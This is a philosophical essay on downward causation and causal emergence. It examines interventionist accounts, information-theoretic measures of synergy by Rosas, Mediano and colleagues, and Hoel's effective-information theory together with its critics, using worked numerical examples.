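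Kim could instead reply that a cause must produce its effect, not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to become pregnant. This is a good objection to defining production as reliable succession, but Kim could reject that definition, since the pill does nothing in the man that prevents a pregnancy. *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* also argues that List and Menzies's solution fails because it gets caught up in disputes about multiple realisation. List and Menzies's rule is still a useful guide to choosing the right grain of description, but it does not refute someone who thinks that causation requires more than difference-making.

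### Changing the whole without its parts

Baumgartner argues that Woodward's original definitions rule out macro causes altogether. Let *M* be a macro variable, *P*₁ the micro variable it supervenes on, and *P*₂ a later micro effect of *P*₁:

1. *M* causes *P*₂ only if an intervention on *M* with respect to *P*₂ is possible.
2. Such an intervention must not be correlated with any cause of *P*₂ that bypasses *M*.
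3. *P*₁ is a cause of this kind, because it affects *P*₂ and its relation to *M* is not causal.
4. *M* cannot change unless *P*₁ changes.
5. Anything that changes *M* is therefore correlated with a change in *P*₁, so no intervention on *M* is possible.
6. Therefore *M* does not cause *P*₂.

Unlike Kim's argument, this one does not assume that *P*₁ is sufficient for *P*₂, or that effects rarely have two separate causes. If either of two neurons can make a third one fire, an experimenter can silence one and stimulate the other, so both can count as causes on Woodward's definition. Nobody can do the same with a macro variable and its micro basis. Leaving *P*₁ out of the model does not solve this problem, because an intervention has to be independent of the effect's other causes whether or not the model includes them (Baumgartner 2013, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism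 Compatible*).

On this reading, even the voltage clamp is not an intervention on voltage, because it changes the voltage by moving charges, and the charges influence the channels. The same reasoning would apply to temperature, pressure and any other macro variable that supervenes on something finer without being identical to it. We could avoid the conclusion by saying, as Kim would, that the voltage is identical to a feature of the arrangement of charges. Otherwise, either a great many well-tested causal claims are false or the definition needs to change.

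Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. Under his amended definition of an intervention, an intervention on *M* may also change *M*'s supervenience basis. Experimenters testing *M* don't have to hold that basis fixed, but they still have to control for the effect's other causes.

The amendment follows from the reason for holding things fixed, which is to rule out rival explanations, though it might look like an exception made to save macro causes. Better food is a rival explanation for the monkey's serotonin because food and rank can vary separately. To find out whether the total weight of a ship's cargo affects how deep the ship sits in the water, we load more crates, since the total can't change while the number and weight of the crates stay the same. The amendment applies the same practice to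 every variable that supervenes on others.

Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that excluding non-causal determinants of an outcome from the list of possible confounders makes causal tests less valid. Baetu also thinks the amendment is unnecessary, because routine experimental designs already avoid some of the confounding. The first objection has some force when researchers do not know a macro variable's basis, since they might then exclude a real confounder by mistake. It has less force for the ship's cargo, where the relation between the total and the crates is clear.

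A more serious limit, as Baumgartner points out, is that an account can allow for macro causes without providing evidence of them. Suppose that only *P*₁ affects *P*₂, and that *M* has no influence. Every experiment that changes *M* also changes *P*₁, so *P*₂ would respond exactly as it would if *M* were a cause too. Some philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, had hoped that interventions could reveal which causal powers a macro property has. Woodward never claimed that interventions could settle the exclusion problem.

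The debate has since moved to causal Bayes nets, which are graphs of causal arrows with probabilities attached. Gebharter used them to defend the exclusion argument. Stern and Eva (2020) reply in *Antireductionist Interventionism* that this defence relies on contentious hidden premises. Whatever the outcome, the amendment seems to be a principled account of which macro variables make a difference. It cannot show that a macro variable has a power its micro basis lacks.

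### When a macro change has no single result

Under the amended definition, anyone who changes a macro variable also changes its micro basis, often without knowing how that basis changes. Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, therefore requires a macro cause to have the same effect however the lower level realises it. Membrane voltage appears to meet this requirement, but total cholesterol may not.

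Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a population in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. The table gives their invented risks, with each group's share of the population calculated from the proportions they assume.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
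|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

People with medium total cholesterol have an average risk of 61 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for those whose total is low. Researchers who measured only the total might conclude that raising it from low to medium is harmful. But a drug that did this by raising HDL would cut the risk to 10 per cent, while one that raised LDL would double it to 80. Spreading the intervention evenly over the two possibilities gives 45 per cent, which is not the effect of either drug. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem if it tested only one drug, because it would produce a clear result with no sign that another way of reaching the same total would do the opposite. (In real patients, trials have cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects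 the heart at all.)

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a population in which the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, at 10 per cent when the total is low, 30 when it is medium and 80 when it is high. Setting the total to medium then gives a 30 per cent risk, whichever component changes. But it has no single effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone. At a medium total, the risk of that disease is 90 per cent if HDL is high and 20 per cent if it is low. Whether a macro variable qualifies as a cause therefore depends on the effect. Similarly, Woodward notes that a single voltage for the whole cell is enough to explain the overall shape of a nerve impulse but not the behaviour of the cell's branches. To explain the branches, some models divide the neuron into as many as a thousand compartments.

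Woodward also accepts a weaker requirement, that nearly all the realisations, or the most likely ones, have the same effect. Temperature meets only this weaker requirement, because a few extremely improbable arrangements of molecules would not produce the usual pressure. The drawback is that some interventions on the macro variable will then have unexpected results.

Uniformity could matter in the dispute over the origin of cancer. Many researchers trace cancer to mutated genes, while others trace it to disrupted tissue organisation, which changes the cells. Malaterre's *Making Sense of Downward Causation in Manipulationism* uses the interventionist account to give the second view a precise meaning. But "disrupted organisation" could be as ambiguous as total cholesterol, because there are many ways to disrupt a tissue. Researchers would need to try several, check that none damaged the genes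 directly, and see whether the cells responded alike. If only one kind of disruption led to tumours, the cause would be that kind and not disorganisation in general.

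## Measuring downward causation with information theory

Experimenters can clamp the voltage of a nerve cell, but they can't directly move the centre of mass of a flying flock. For many systems, researchers have only recordings of how each part changed over time. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, propose a way to detect downward causation in such recordings and measure it in bits. They look for information about a part's future that the parts' present states provide together but that no single part's state provides alone.

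### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mutual information between *X* and *Y*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a variable that predicts the toss perfectly gives one bit of information about it, and an unrelated variable gives none.

The information two sources give about a target can be redundant, synergistic or unique. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, use our eyes as an example. We can see an object's colour with either eye shut, so the eyes carry that information redundantly. Some of our sense of depth is synergistic information, because it comes from comparing the two images and we lose it when we close either eye. Information is unique if only one source carries it, as when the left eye can see something far to the left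 but the nose hides it from the right eye.

For two sources, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a target, *Y*, the amounts add up as follows:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Redundant + Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Synergistic

*I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = Redundant + Unique₁

*I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = Redundant + Unique₂

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but that gives them only three equations for four unknowns. They usually add a definition of redundancy to determine the other three. Several definitions are in use, including one proposed in *Decomposing past and future* (2023), and they can give different answers for the same data.

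### Two rules for two bits

The smallest example of downward causation in this theory consists of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the next step, the first bit becomes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A coin flip sets the second bit.

A different rule preserves the pair's parity, meaning whether the bits match or differ. The next pair is chosen at random from the two pairs with the same parity.

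| Present pair | First bit's next value under the XOR rule | Next pair under the parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

Under the XOR rule, if we know only that the first bit is 0, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the second bit. The same is true if the first bit is 1, so the first bit gives 0 bits of information about its own next value. The second bit alone also gives 0 bits, but the pair gives 1 bit. Since none of the amounts in the equations can be negative, the redundant and unique information must both be zero, and the whole bit is synergistic. This follows without a definition of redundancy. Rosas and colleagues call this downward causation because parity, a property of the pair, predicts the next value of one particular part.

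Under the parity rule, each bit's next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the present pair is. The complete present state therefore gives 0 bits of information about either bit's next value, but 1 bit about the next parity. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling and compare a feature like the parity to a "statistical ghost", which persists although no individual part influences it or responds to it.

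*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules with a third, which copies the first bit into the second. An older measure of how well a system integrates information subtracts the information each part carries about its own future from the information the whole carries about its own. It equals 1 for all three rules, although only the XOR rule involves downward causation.

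In the general theory, a macro feature *V* that supervenes on the micro state is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. *V* exerts downward causation if that information concerns an individual part, and is purely decoupled if it concerns only later collective features. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has a causally emergent feature exactly when its present parts carry synergistic information about its future. This synergy is the sum of two indices, one for downward causation and one for decoupling, so researchers can in principle measure both without first choosing a macro feature.

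They can also make the test stricter by comparing *V* with groups of parts. At order 1, information counts if no single part carries it, while at order 2 it counts only if no pair carries it either. Suppose that in a system of a thousand bits, one bit always becomes the XOR of two others. At order 1, this is a full bit of downward causation, although the other 998 present bits are irrelevant. At order 2, it doesn't count, because a pair carries the information. According to Mediano and colleagues' 2022 review, most published results from real data and simulations use order 1. Such results can show that some parts matter in combination, but not that the whole system does.

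### Criteria for large systems

The number of terms in the full decomposition grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer three quantities that require only the mutual information between pairs of variables. At order 1, with a prime marking a variable's later value, they are:

Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σⱼ *I*(*X*ⱼ; *V*′)

Δ = maxⱼ [*I*(*V*; *X*ⱼ′) − Σᵢ *I*(*X*ᵢ; *X*ⱼ′)]

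Γ = maxⱼ *I*(*V*; *X*ⱼ′)

Ψ is how much the macro feature predicts about its own future, minus the sum of how much each part alone predicts about that future. Δ is the same difference calculated for the future of a single part, using the part for which the difference is largest. Γ is the most that the macro feature predicts about the future of any single part.

If Ψ is above zero, *V* is causally emergent. If Δ is above zero, *V* exerts downward causation. If Ψ is above zero and Γ is exactly zero, *V* is decoupled. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a zero or negative value of Ψ or Δ rules nothing out. The two-bit rules show why, taking parity as *V*:

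| Rule | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity-preserving | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Parity is causally emergent under the XOR rule because it predicts the first bit's next value. But Ψ is zero, because the coin flip that sets the second bit makes the next parity random. Calculating Ψ alone would therefore miss the standard example of downward causation.

### Particles, flocks and brain recordings

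Rosas and colleagues tested their criteria on three systems. The first was the Game of Life, on a grid of 225 cells. In each trial they set two "particles", small self-sustaining patterns such as gliders, on course to collide, then ran the game for 1,000 steps until it settled. The macro feature was a list of the types of particle present, without their positions or directions. Ψ was 0.58, which meets the criterion for emergence. Γ was 0.009, compared with 0.99 for the information that the list gave about its own future. Because Γ was tiny but not zero, they concluded only that the particles may be decoupled from the cells.

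This test is fairly easy to pass. The researchers varied the particles' positions from trial to trial, so knowing whether a particular cell is on gives little information about which types are present. Comparing the list with clusters of neighbouring cells would be a harder test.

The second system was a simulated flock of ten birds. Each bird steered towards the centre of the flock, lined up with its neighbours and avoided the nearest one. The macro feature was the flock's centre of mass. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre, and with strong avoidance, they scattered. Ψ was positive in between, where flocks kept forming and breaking up. It was not positive when the birds scattered, because their centre was hard to predict from its own past, or when they circled, because the individual birds' contributions to predicting the centre added up to more than the centre's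 own past provided, even though that past predicted it well.

The third test used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain, made while the animal reached for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a program to estimate the position of the macaque's wrist from the 64 signals, and used this estimate as the macro feature. They could not use the actual position because it does not supervene on what the electrodes recorded, and a variable unrelated to the electrodes could pass the test just by predicting its own future. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for intervals of up to about a fifth of a second. When they retrained the program on wrist positions in shuffled order, Ψ was significantly lower, so the smoothness of the signals alone does not explain the result. However, the researchers constructed the estimate, and the result does not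 establish that anything in the macaque's brain uses it.

For all three systems, Rosas and colleagues report whether the feature is emergent, but they give no value of Δ, the criterion for downward causation. Their values of Γ still set an upper limit. Γ is the largest amount of information that *V* carries about any single part, and they require that the information only *V* carries about a part cannot exceed all the information it carries about that part. The list of particle types therefore exerted at most 0.009 of downward causation on any cell, and the estimated wrist position at most 0.049 on any electrode's signal. By the theory's definition, these two features had almost no effect on individual parts, though some other macro feature might have more.

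Later work on human brain scans, described in the 2022 review, also measured decoupling rather than downward causation. It compared pairs of brain regions and found mostly redundant information in areas that handle the senses and movement. Synergy was more prominent in association areas, which combine several kinds of information and have expanded most in human evolution.

### Counting shared information once

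The circling flock failed the test because Ψ subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. Suppose ten parts all have the same colour, and each also has a switch. The colour and the parity of the switches persist, but nothing else about the switches does. If *V* records both, at one bit each, it gives two bits about its own future. Each part gives one bit about that future, the colour, so the sum over the parts is ten bits and Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8. Subtracting the colour once instead of ten times would give the true synergy of one bit, the parity.

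Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the surplus back. With *n* parts, their first correction is:

Corrected Ψ = Ψ + (*n* − 1) × *R*

Here *R* is the information about *V*′ that all the parts share. In the example it is one bit, so the corrected value is −8 + 9, or 1. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups of parts. The full series gives the order-1 synergy exactly, for whichever definition of redundancy researchers choose.

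They applied this to the simulated flock, with 20 runs at each setting, and to films of six schools of ten ayu each, a Japanese river fish. They again used the centre of mass as the macro feature.

| Group | Average Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, medium avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated birds, high avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
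| Ayu | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The fish and the circling birds now count as emergent. With the full series of corrections, the circling birds score higher than the birds with medium avoidance, so emergence no longer peaks between order and disorder as it did in the 2020 results.

For the fish, Δ rose only from −1.28 to −1.10. Sas and colleagues take this to suggest there is no downward causation, but a negative Δ is inconclusive because a positive Δ is sufficient, but not necessary, for downward causation. We still do not know whether a school's centre of mass exerts downward causation on a fish in this sense.

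The correction also makes the value of Ψ depend on how redundancy is defined, whereas a positive uncorrected Ψ is evidence of emergence under any suitable definition. Sas and colleagues take *R* to be the smallest amount of information that any one part provides, and note that in Gaussian systems, whose variables follow bell curves, this behaves much like other definitions.

The correction can be badly wrong in other cases. Suppose two unrelated coins lie untouched on a table, each equally likely to show heads or tails. If *V* records both, it gives two bits about its own future and each coin gives one, so Ψ is zero. The coins share no information, so nothing should be added back. But the correction adds the smallest amount that either coin gives, which is one bit, so the corrected Ψ is 1 and the unrelated coins count as emergent. A corrected value above zero is therefore weaker evidence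 of emergence than an uncorrected one.

### Which part does the whole affect?

The 2020 index of downward causation is also flawed because it covers all the parts together. Under the XOR rule it equals one bit, but this does not show that only the first of the two bits is affected. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, criticise Rosas and colleagues for not distinguishing the target. The criticism is fair for the index, but the 2020 definition for a particular macro feature does specify which parts the feature predicts.

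Yang and colleagues define a separate amount of downward causation for each part *j*:

DCⱼ = EI(*X* → *X*ⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(*X*ᵢ → *X*ⱼ′)

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information that results from intervening to make every present state equally likely. *X* is the complete present state and *X*ᵢ is one part of it. Under the XOR rule, DC is 1 for the first bit and 0 for the second.

They also divide the total into two components and illustrate this with an example of three bits. The first bit's next value is (*X*₁ AND *X*₂) XOR *X*₃, where AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The three bits together determine this value, so they provide 1 bit of information about it. Individually, *X*₁ and *X*₂ provide none and *X*₃ provides 0.189 bits, which leaves 0.811 bits of downward causation.

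Yang and colleagues divide this downward causation by treating the other two bits as the first bit's environment. *X*₂ and *X*₃ together give 0.5 bits of information about the outcome. When *X*₂ is 0, the outcome is *X*₃, but when *X*₂ is 1, it also depends on *X*₁. *X*₃ alone gives 0.189 bits, so the other 0.311 are synergy within the environment. The remaining 0.5 bits of downward causation require knowing both the first bit and its environment. Yang and colleagues call this component flexibility because the first bit's state changes how it responds to its environment.

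Setting the parts independently at random removes any correlation between them, such as the similar movements of birds in a flock. Yang and colleagues argue that this also removes all redundancy, so they need no separate definition of it. Under some definitions, however, independent parts can still carry redundant information. If a part's next value is the AND of two independent binary inputs, each input alone provides 0.311 bits of information about that value, and the pair provides 0.811 bits. Yang and colleagues subtract both individual amounts from the pair's total and get 0.189 bits of synergy. Under the definition that Sas and colleagues use, the two inputs share 0.311 bits, and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

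Interventions that make every state equally likely include states that the system may never enter, such as birds scattered at random across the sky. Researchers also need to know the rule that takes each state to the next, or learn it from data. Yang and colleagues learned it by training a neural network to forecast ozone levels in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. They caution that their results describe how the network responds to changes in its inputs, and would describe the atmosphere only if the network included every relevant cause. It did not include emissions, for example. They also cannot guarantee that the synergy calculated for continuous variables like these will never be negative.

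### What the parts predict together

Rosas and colleagues describe an emergent feature as having a causal influence "not mediated by any of the parts of the system". This is true only of the parts taken one at a time. Anyone who knows both bits under the XOR rule can work out the first bit's next value, and learning the parity as well would add nothing. The theory guarantees this for every system, because its definition of supervenience requires that *V* give no further information about the future once the complete micro state is known:

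*I*(*V*; *X*′ | *X*) = 0

The vertical bar means "given that we already know".

For this reason, a positive value does not rebut Kim's exclusion argument. In that argument, the macro cause competes with the whole arrangement of parts, but the measure compares *V* only with single parts or small groups. A positive value also does not show strong emergence, since an XOR gate with a wire to each bit is an ordinary interaction between parts. Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns predictive power rather than explanation, and acknowledge that their two-bit examples are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, since anyone can see immediately what those systems will do. "Downward causation" is therefore a misleading name for what is a precise and useful measure of how far the effect of one part depends on the state of the others.

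### Prediction without influence

Whether the measure shows causation of any kind depends on where the probabilities come from. In their 2022 review, Mediano and colleagues point out that the formulas work equally well with data from observations and from interventions. With observations alone, the measure generally shows only what predicts what.

The difference can be large. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether two visible bits will match or differ, and a third visible bit copies the result of the toss a moment later. The parity of the first two bits then predicts the third perfectly, though neither bit predicts it alone. A recording of the three bits would show one bit of downward causation. But if an experimenter flipped one of the first two bits, the third would not change.

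Mediano and colleagues reply that the two approaches agree when researchers have measured all the relevant variables, so the limitation is in the measurements rather than the theory. This is correct, but 64 electrodes miss most of the relevant activity in a brain. The macaque results therefore show only that the pattern across the electrodes helps predict later activity. To show that the pattern influences that activity, researchers would have to change it, with the usual precautions against side effects.

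### The same bits described differently

The result also depends on what counts as a part. Under the XOR rule, we could describe the present pair by its parity and its second bit instead of by its first and second bits. This description keeps all the information, because the parity and the second bit together determine the first. The first bit's next value is the present parity, so one of the new parts gives the whole bit of information about it and the other gives none. The synergy and the downward causation therefore disappear, although the system behaves as before.

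If we redescribe the next pair in the same way, the present parity predicts neither the next parity nor the next second bit, since the coin flip makes both random. But it does predict whether those two will match. One present part therefore predicts only a joint feature of the future parts. Mediano and colleagues (2025) classify this as *upward* causation, so changing the description has reversed the direction.

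The 2022 review defends this dependence, arguing that a theory about how parts relate to wholes should give different answers when the parts are different. This is a good defence when we have independent reasons for choosing the parts. If the two bits are lamps on opposite walls, we can switch either one without touching the other. In the new description, changing the second bit while keeping the parity fixed would mean switching both lamps, so the lamps are a better choice of parts. Individual birds and fish are good choices for similar reasons.

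The electrode signals are not natural parts of the brain, because each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many neurons, and moving the electrodes would change the mixture. Rosas and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest studying systems that remain emergent under every reasonable choice of parts. For the macaque, that would mean repeating the analysis with different combinations of the 64 signals and checking whether Ψ stays positive.

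## Whether a coarser level can have more causal power

A macro level might matter causally even if no whole influences its own parts. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a coarse description of a system can contain stronger causal relationships than a finer one. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced this theory in 2013 and called the effect causal emergence. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, distinguish it from Rosas and colleagues' theory, which uses the same name for synergy among the parts.

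Hoel compares how macro states affect later macro states with how micro states affect later micro states. This is a comparison between coarser and finer descriptions of the same system, and it doesn't involve a whole acting on its own parts, so the theory could be true even if downward causation never happened.

### Effective information in a system with four states

The 2013 theory measures causal strength by effective information, which Yang and colleagues later used. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an intervention makes every present state equally likely. In *A primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel gives the example of a faulty light. If flipping the switch up turns the bulb on only 80 per cent of the time, and flipping it down always turns the bulb off, the effective information is 0.61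 bits. A reliable switch gives 1 bit, and a reliable dimmer with 256 settings gives 8 bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each, and from state 4 it stays at 4. If we start it in each state equally often, each state is equally likely to come next, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. No uncertainty remains if we know the present state is 4, but if it is 1, 2 or 3, there are three equally likely next states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Since this applies to three of the four states, the average remaining uncertainty is three quarters of 1.58, or 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

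We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state *A* and call state 4 *B*. *A* always leads to *A*, and *B* always leads to *B*. If we start the system in *A* and *B* equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The macro description therefore has 1 bit of effective information, compared with 0.81 bits for the micro description.

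Hoel attributes such gains to less noise and less convergence. Noise means that one state can lead to several next states, and convergence means that several states lead to the same one. Two coefficients capture this for a system with *n* states:

determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state once we know the present one) / log₂ *n*

degeneracy = 1 − (uncertainty about the next state before we know the present one) / log₂ *n*

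Effective information is (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*. In the example, grouping raises it only by removing noise. If states 1, 2 and 3 all moved to state 1 instead, the example would show the effect of convergence alone.

| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ *n* | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, four states | 0.41 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Convergent, four states | 1 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.81 |
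| Either one, grouped into *A* and *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A description with two states can hold less information than one with four, so log₂ *n* falls from 2 to 1, but the other changes outweigh this loss.

### Using the same interventions at both scales

Both four-state systems give 0.81 bits because the next state depends only on whether the present state is state 4. When we choose the four states equally often, the system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time, and a yes-or-no fact with odds of three to one contains 0.81 bits. Choosing *A* and *B* equally often starts the system in state 4 half the time, which raises the information to a full bit, so the gain comes entirely from choosing state 4 more often.

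We can check this by using the macro intervention at the micro level. Choosing *A* half the time, and spreading that half evenly over its members, gives states 1, 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The uncertainty about the next micro state is then 1.79 bits, and knowing the present state reduces it to 0.79. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the macro description. If we instead start the four micro states equally often and record only *A* or *B*, the macro description gives 0.81 bits. The two descriptions give the same value whenever the interventions match.

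The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In his example, seven of eight states move to state 1 and the eighth stays put, which gives 0.54 bits before grouping and 1 bit after. Aaronson called the difference a "normalization issue". Anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state, so with matching interventions the micro description can never be less informative.

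Hoel replied that matching interventions would make macro experiments nonsensical. To test a light switch, we flip it up and down equally often, without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that make it up. Hoel also pointed out that some macro descriptions leave out a component, and argued that a matching micro description would have to leave it out too, and so would no longer be micro.

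The point about light switches is correct and justifies using equal weights to measure how well a switch works, but not comparing the result with a number from a different set of micro interventions and concluding that the macro level has more causal power. The argument about missing components is weaker, because two experiments can use the same interventions even if one records every component and the other only some.

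Hoel also compares macro states to the codes that engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. A good code reaches the line's capacity, the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs. The comparison is apt, but it supports Aaronson, because the micro level already has this capacity. If we start the four-state system in state 1 half the time and state 4 half the time, the micro description gives 1 bit without any grouping. Choosing all four states equally often doesn't use the full capacity.

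### Groups whose members behave differently

In these examples, the grouped states have identical effects. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's theory also allows macro states whose members have very different effects. An instruction to put the system into such a state is ambiguous, like an instruction to raise someone's total cholesterol.

A small change to the four-state system shows the problem. Suppose that states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability. State 3 leads to 4 with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise to 1 or 2, and state 4 stays at 4. Grouping 1, 2 and 3 as *A*, with 4 as *B*, still raises effective information, from about 0.69 bits to 0.76. Hoel's method averages over the members of the group, so *A* has a 10 per cent chance of leading to *B*. But no member of *A* has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, since the chance is zero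 from states 1 and 2 and 30 per cent from state 3.

Eberhardt and Lee's other main criticism is that the result can depend on whether we group the states before or after we skip time steps. If we group first in the same system, *A* leads to *B* with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, so the chance of reaching *B* within two steps is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. This macro model overstates the chance. If we follow the micro states for two steps and then group them, the chance is only 10 per cent, because no state leads to state 3 and so the system can leave *A* only on the first step.

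Eberhardt and Lee attribute these problems to the averaging and to the uniform distribution, which is not part of the system. One of their referees partly defended Hoel, arguing that uniform interventions are acceptable for studying a mechanism's own nature, but not for studying what a system actually does over time. This is a reasonable limit on the theory, but the ambiguity remains because it lies in the mechanism itself.

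### More causation or a better explanation?

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts that effective information measures something useful but denies that it measures new causal powers. He starts from the point Baumgartner also raised, that changing a macro state changes its micro basis. If grouping states added causal power, something at the micro level should change to match, but only our description has changed. Dewhurst compares macro states to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that let us describe and predict a system more efficiently than a complete list of its details would. On this view, causal emergence identifies the scale that gives the best causal explanations.

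Hoel has long accepted supervenience, so the disagreement is mainly over what "causal power" means. One possible answer to Dewhurst is that the gain does not depend on using effective information. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found causal emergence with all of them. They showed that this is because the measures all combine sufficiency (how reliably a cause leads to its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect happens without that cause), or close relatives of the two. Because the measures share these components, their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be. Comolatti and Hoel also concede that average effective information shows no gain when they weight states by how often the system visits them,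 as Aaronson's argument implies.

One of these measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, helps show what the macro description contributes. It is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. The table gives its values for the original noisy system, assuming the alternatives to each cause are equally likely.

| Cause | Effect | Probability with the cause | Probability without it | Difference |
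|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | State 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| State 1 | *A* | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *A* | *A* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rise from 1/9 to 1/3 comes from choosing a less specific effect. It is easier to bring about "1, 2 or 3" than to bring about 1, so we learn little about the cause from this part of the gain. The rise from 1/3 to 1 is more interesting because it does concern the cause. State 1 is enough to produce *A*, but it is not necessary, because states 2 and 3 would also have produced it. List and Menzies found the same advantage in saying that a pigeon pecked because the target was red rather than because it was crimson. This is a good reason to prefer the macro cause in an explanation, but it does not show that the macro state does anything its members do not.

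### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel replaced effective information with a new measure to answer the complaint about uniform interventions. The original theory also selected a single best scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. Hoel published the revised theory in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026).

The new measure of causal power has two versions. One adds average sufficiency to average necessity and subtracts 1. The other is determinism minus degeneracy, which is effective information divided by log₂ *n*. Both reach 1 only when every state leads to a single next state and no two states lead to the same one.

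Hoel then follows a path from the micro description to a macro one, merging states a few at a time. The path ends at the scale with the most causal power, or at the most detailed such scale if several tie. Each scale along the way receives credit for the power it adds to the scale before. For the original four-state system, using the second version, the path looks like this:

| Scale | Causal power | Credit |
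|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain over the micro description, 0.59, is the system's degree of causal emergence. Hoel also uses the entropy formula to measure how evenly the gain is spread over the path, and calls the result emergent complexity. For this system it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. When Hoel compared two eight-state systems, the one with a clear intermediate structure scored 2.07 bits, compared with 1.67 for the one without.

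The middle row of the table shows that a scale can receive a share of the credit without being a natural one. States 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, so merging only 1 and 2 reflects no difference in the system, and we could equally have merged 2 and 3. The scale still receives 0.17 of the credit because a description with one redundant distinction scores better than a description with two.

Hoel does discard groupings that misrepresent the dynamics. The test starts a simulated walker in every micro state and compares its movements over five steps with those the macro model predicts. It would reject the ambiguous grouping above, because a walker in state 1 can never reach state 4, but the macro model gives it a 10 per cent chance of getting there on the first step. This answers both of Eberhardt and Lee's criticisms well.

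### Whether the revision escapes Aaronson's objection

The new measure can show a gain even when the interventions match. In the four-state system with weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, both descriptions give 1 bit, but the new measure is 0.5 for the micro description and 1 for the macro description. Hoel's own test is an eight-state system made of two blocks of four, in which each state leads to any member of its block with equal probability. If the eight states are chosen equally often, so are the two blocks, and the interventions match. Effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no causal emergence under the old theory. On the new measure, causal power rises from 1/3 at the micro scale to 1 at the macro scale.

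Hoel concludes that the old theory underestimated macro causation. But both scales give the same single bit of information, so the macro description's higher score must come from the divisor. The second version of the measure defines causal power as the information divided by log₂ *n*, the most that a description with *n* states could contain. The one bit is divided by 3 for the micro description, which has eight states, and by 1 for the macro description, which has two. If we split each of the eight states in two by some detail that changes at random, the micro score falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although the blocks affect the future exactly as before.

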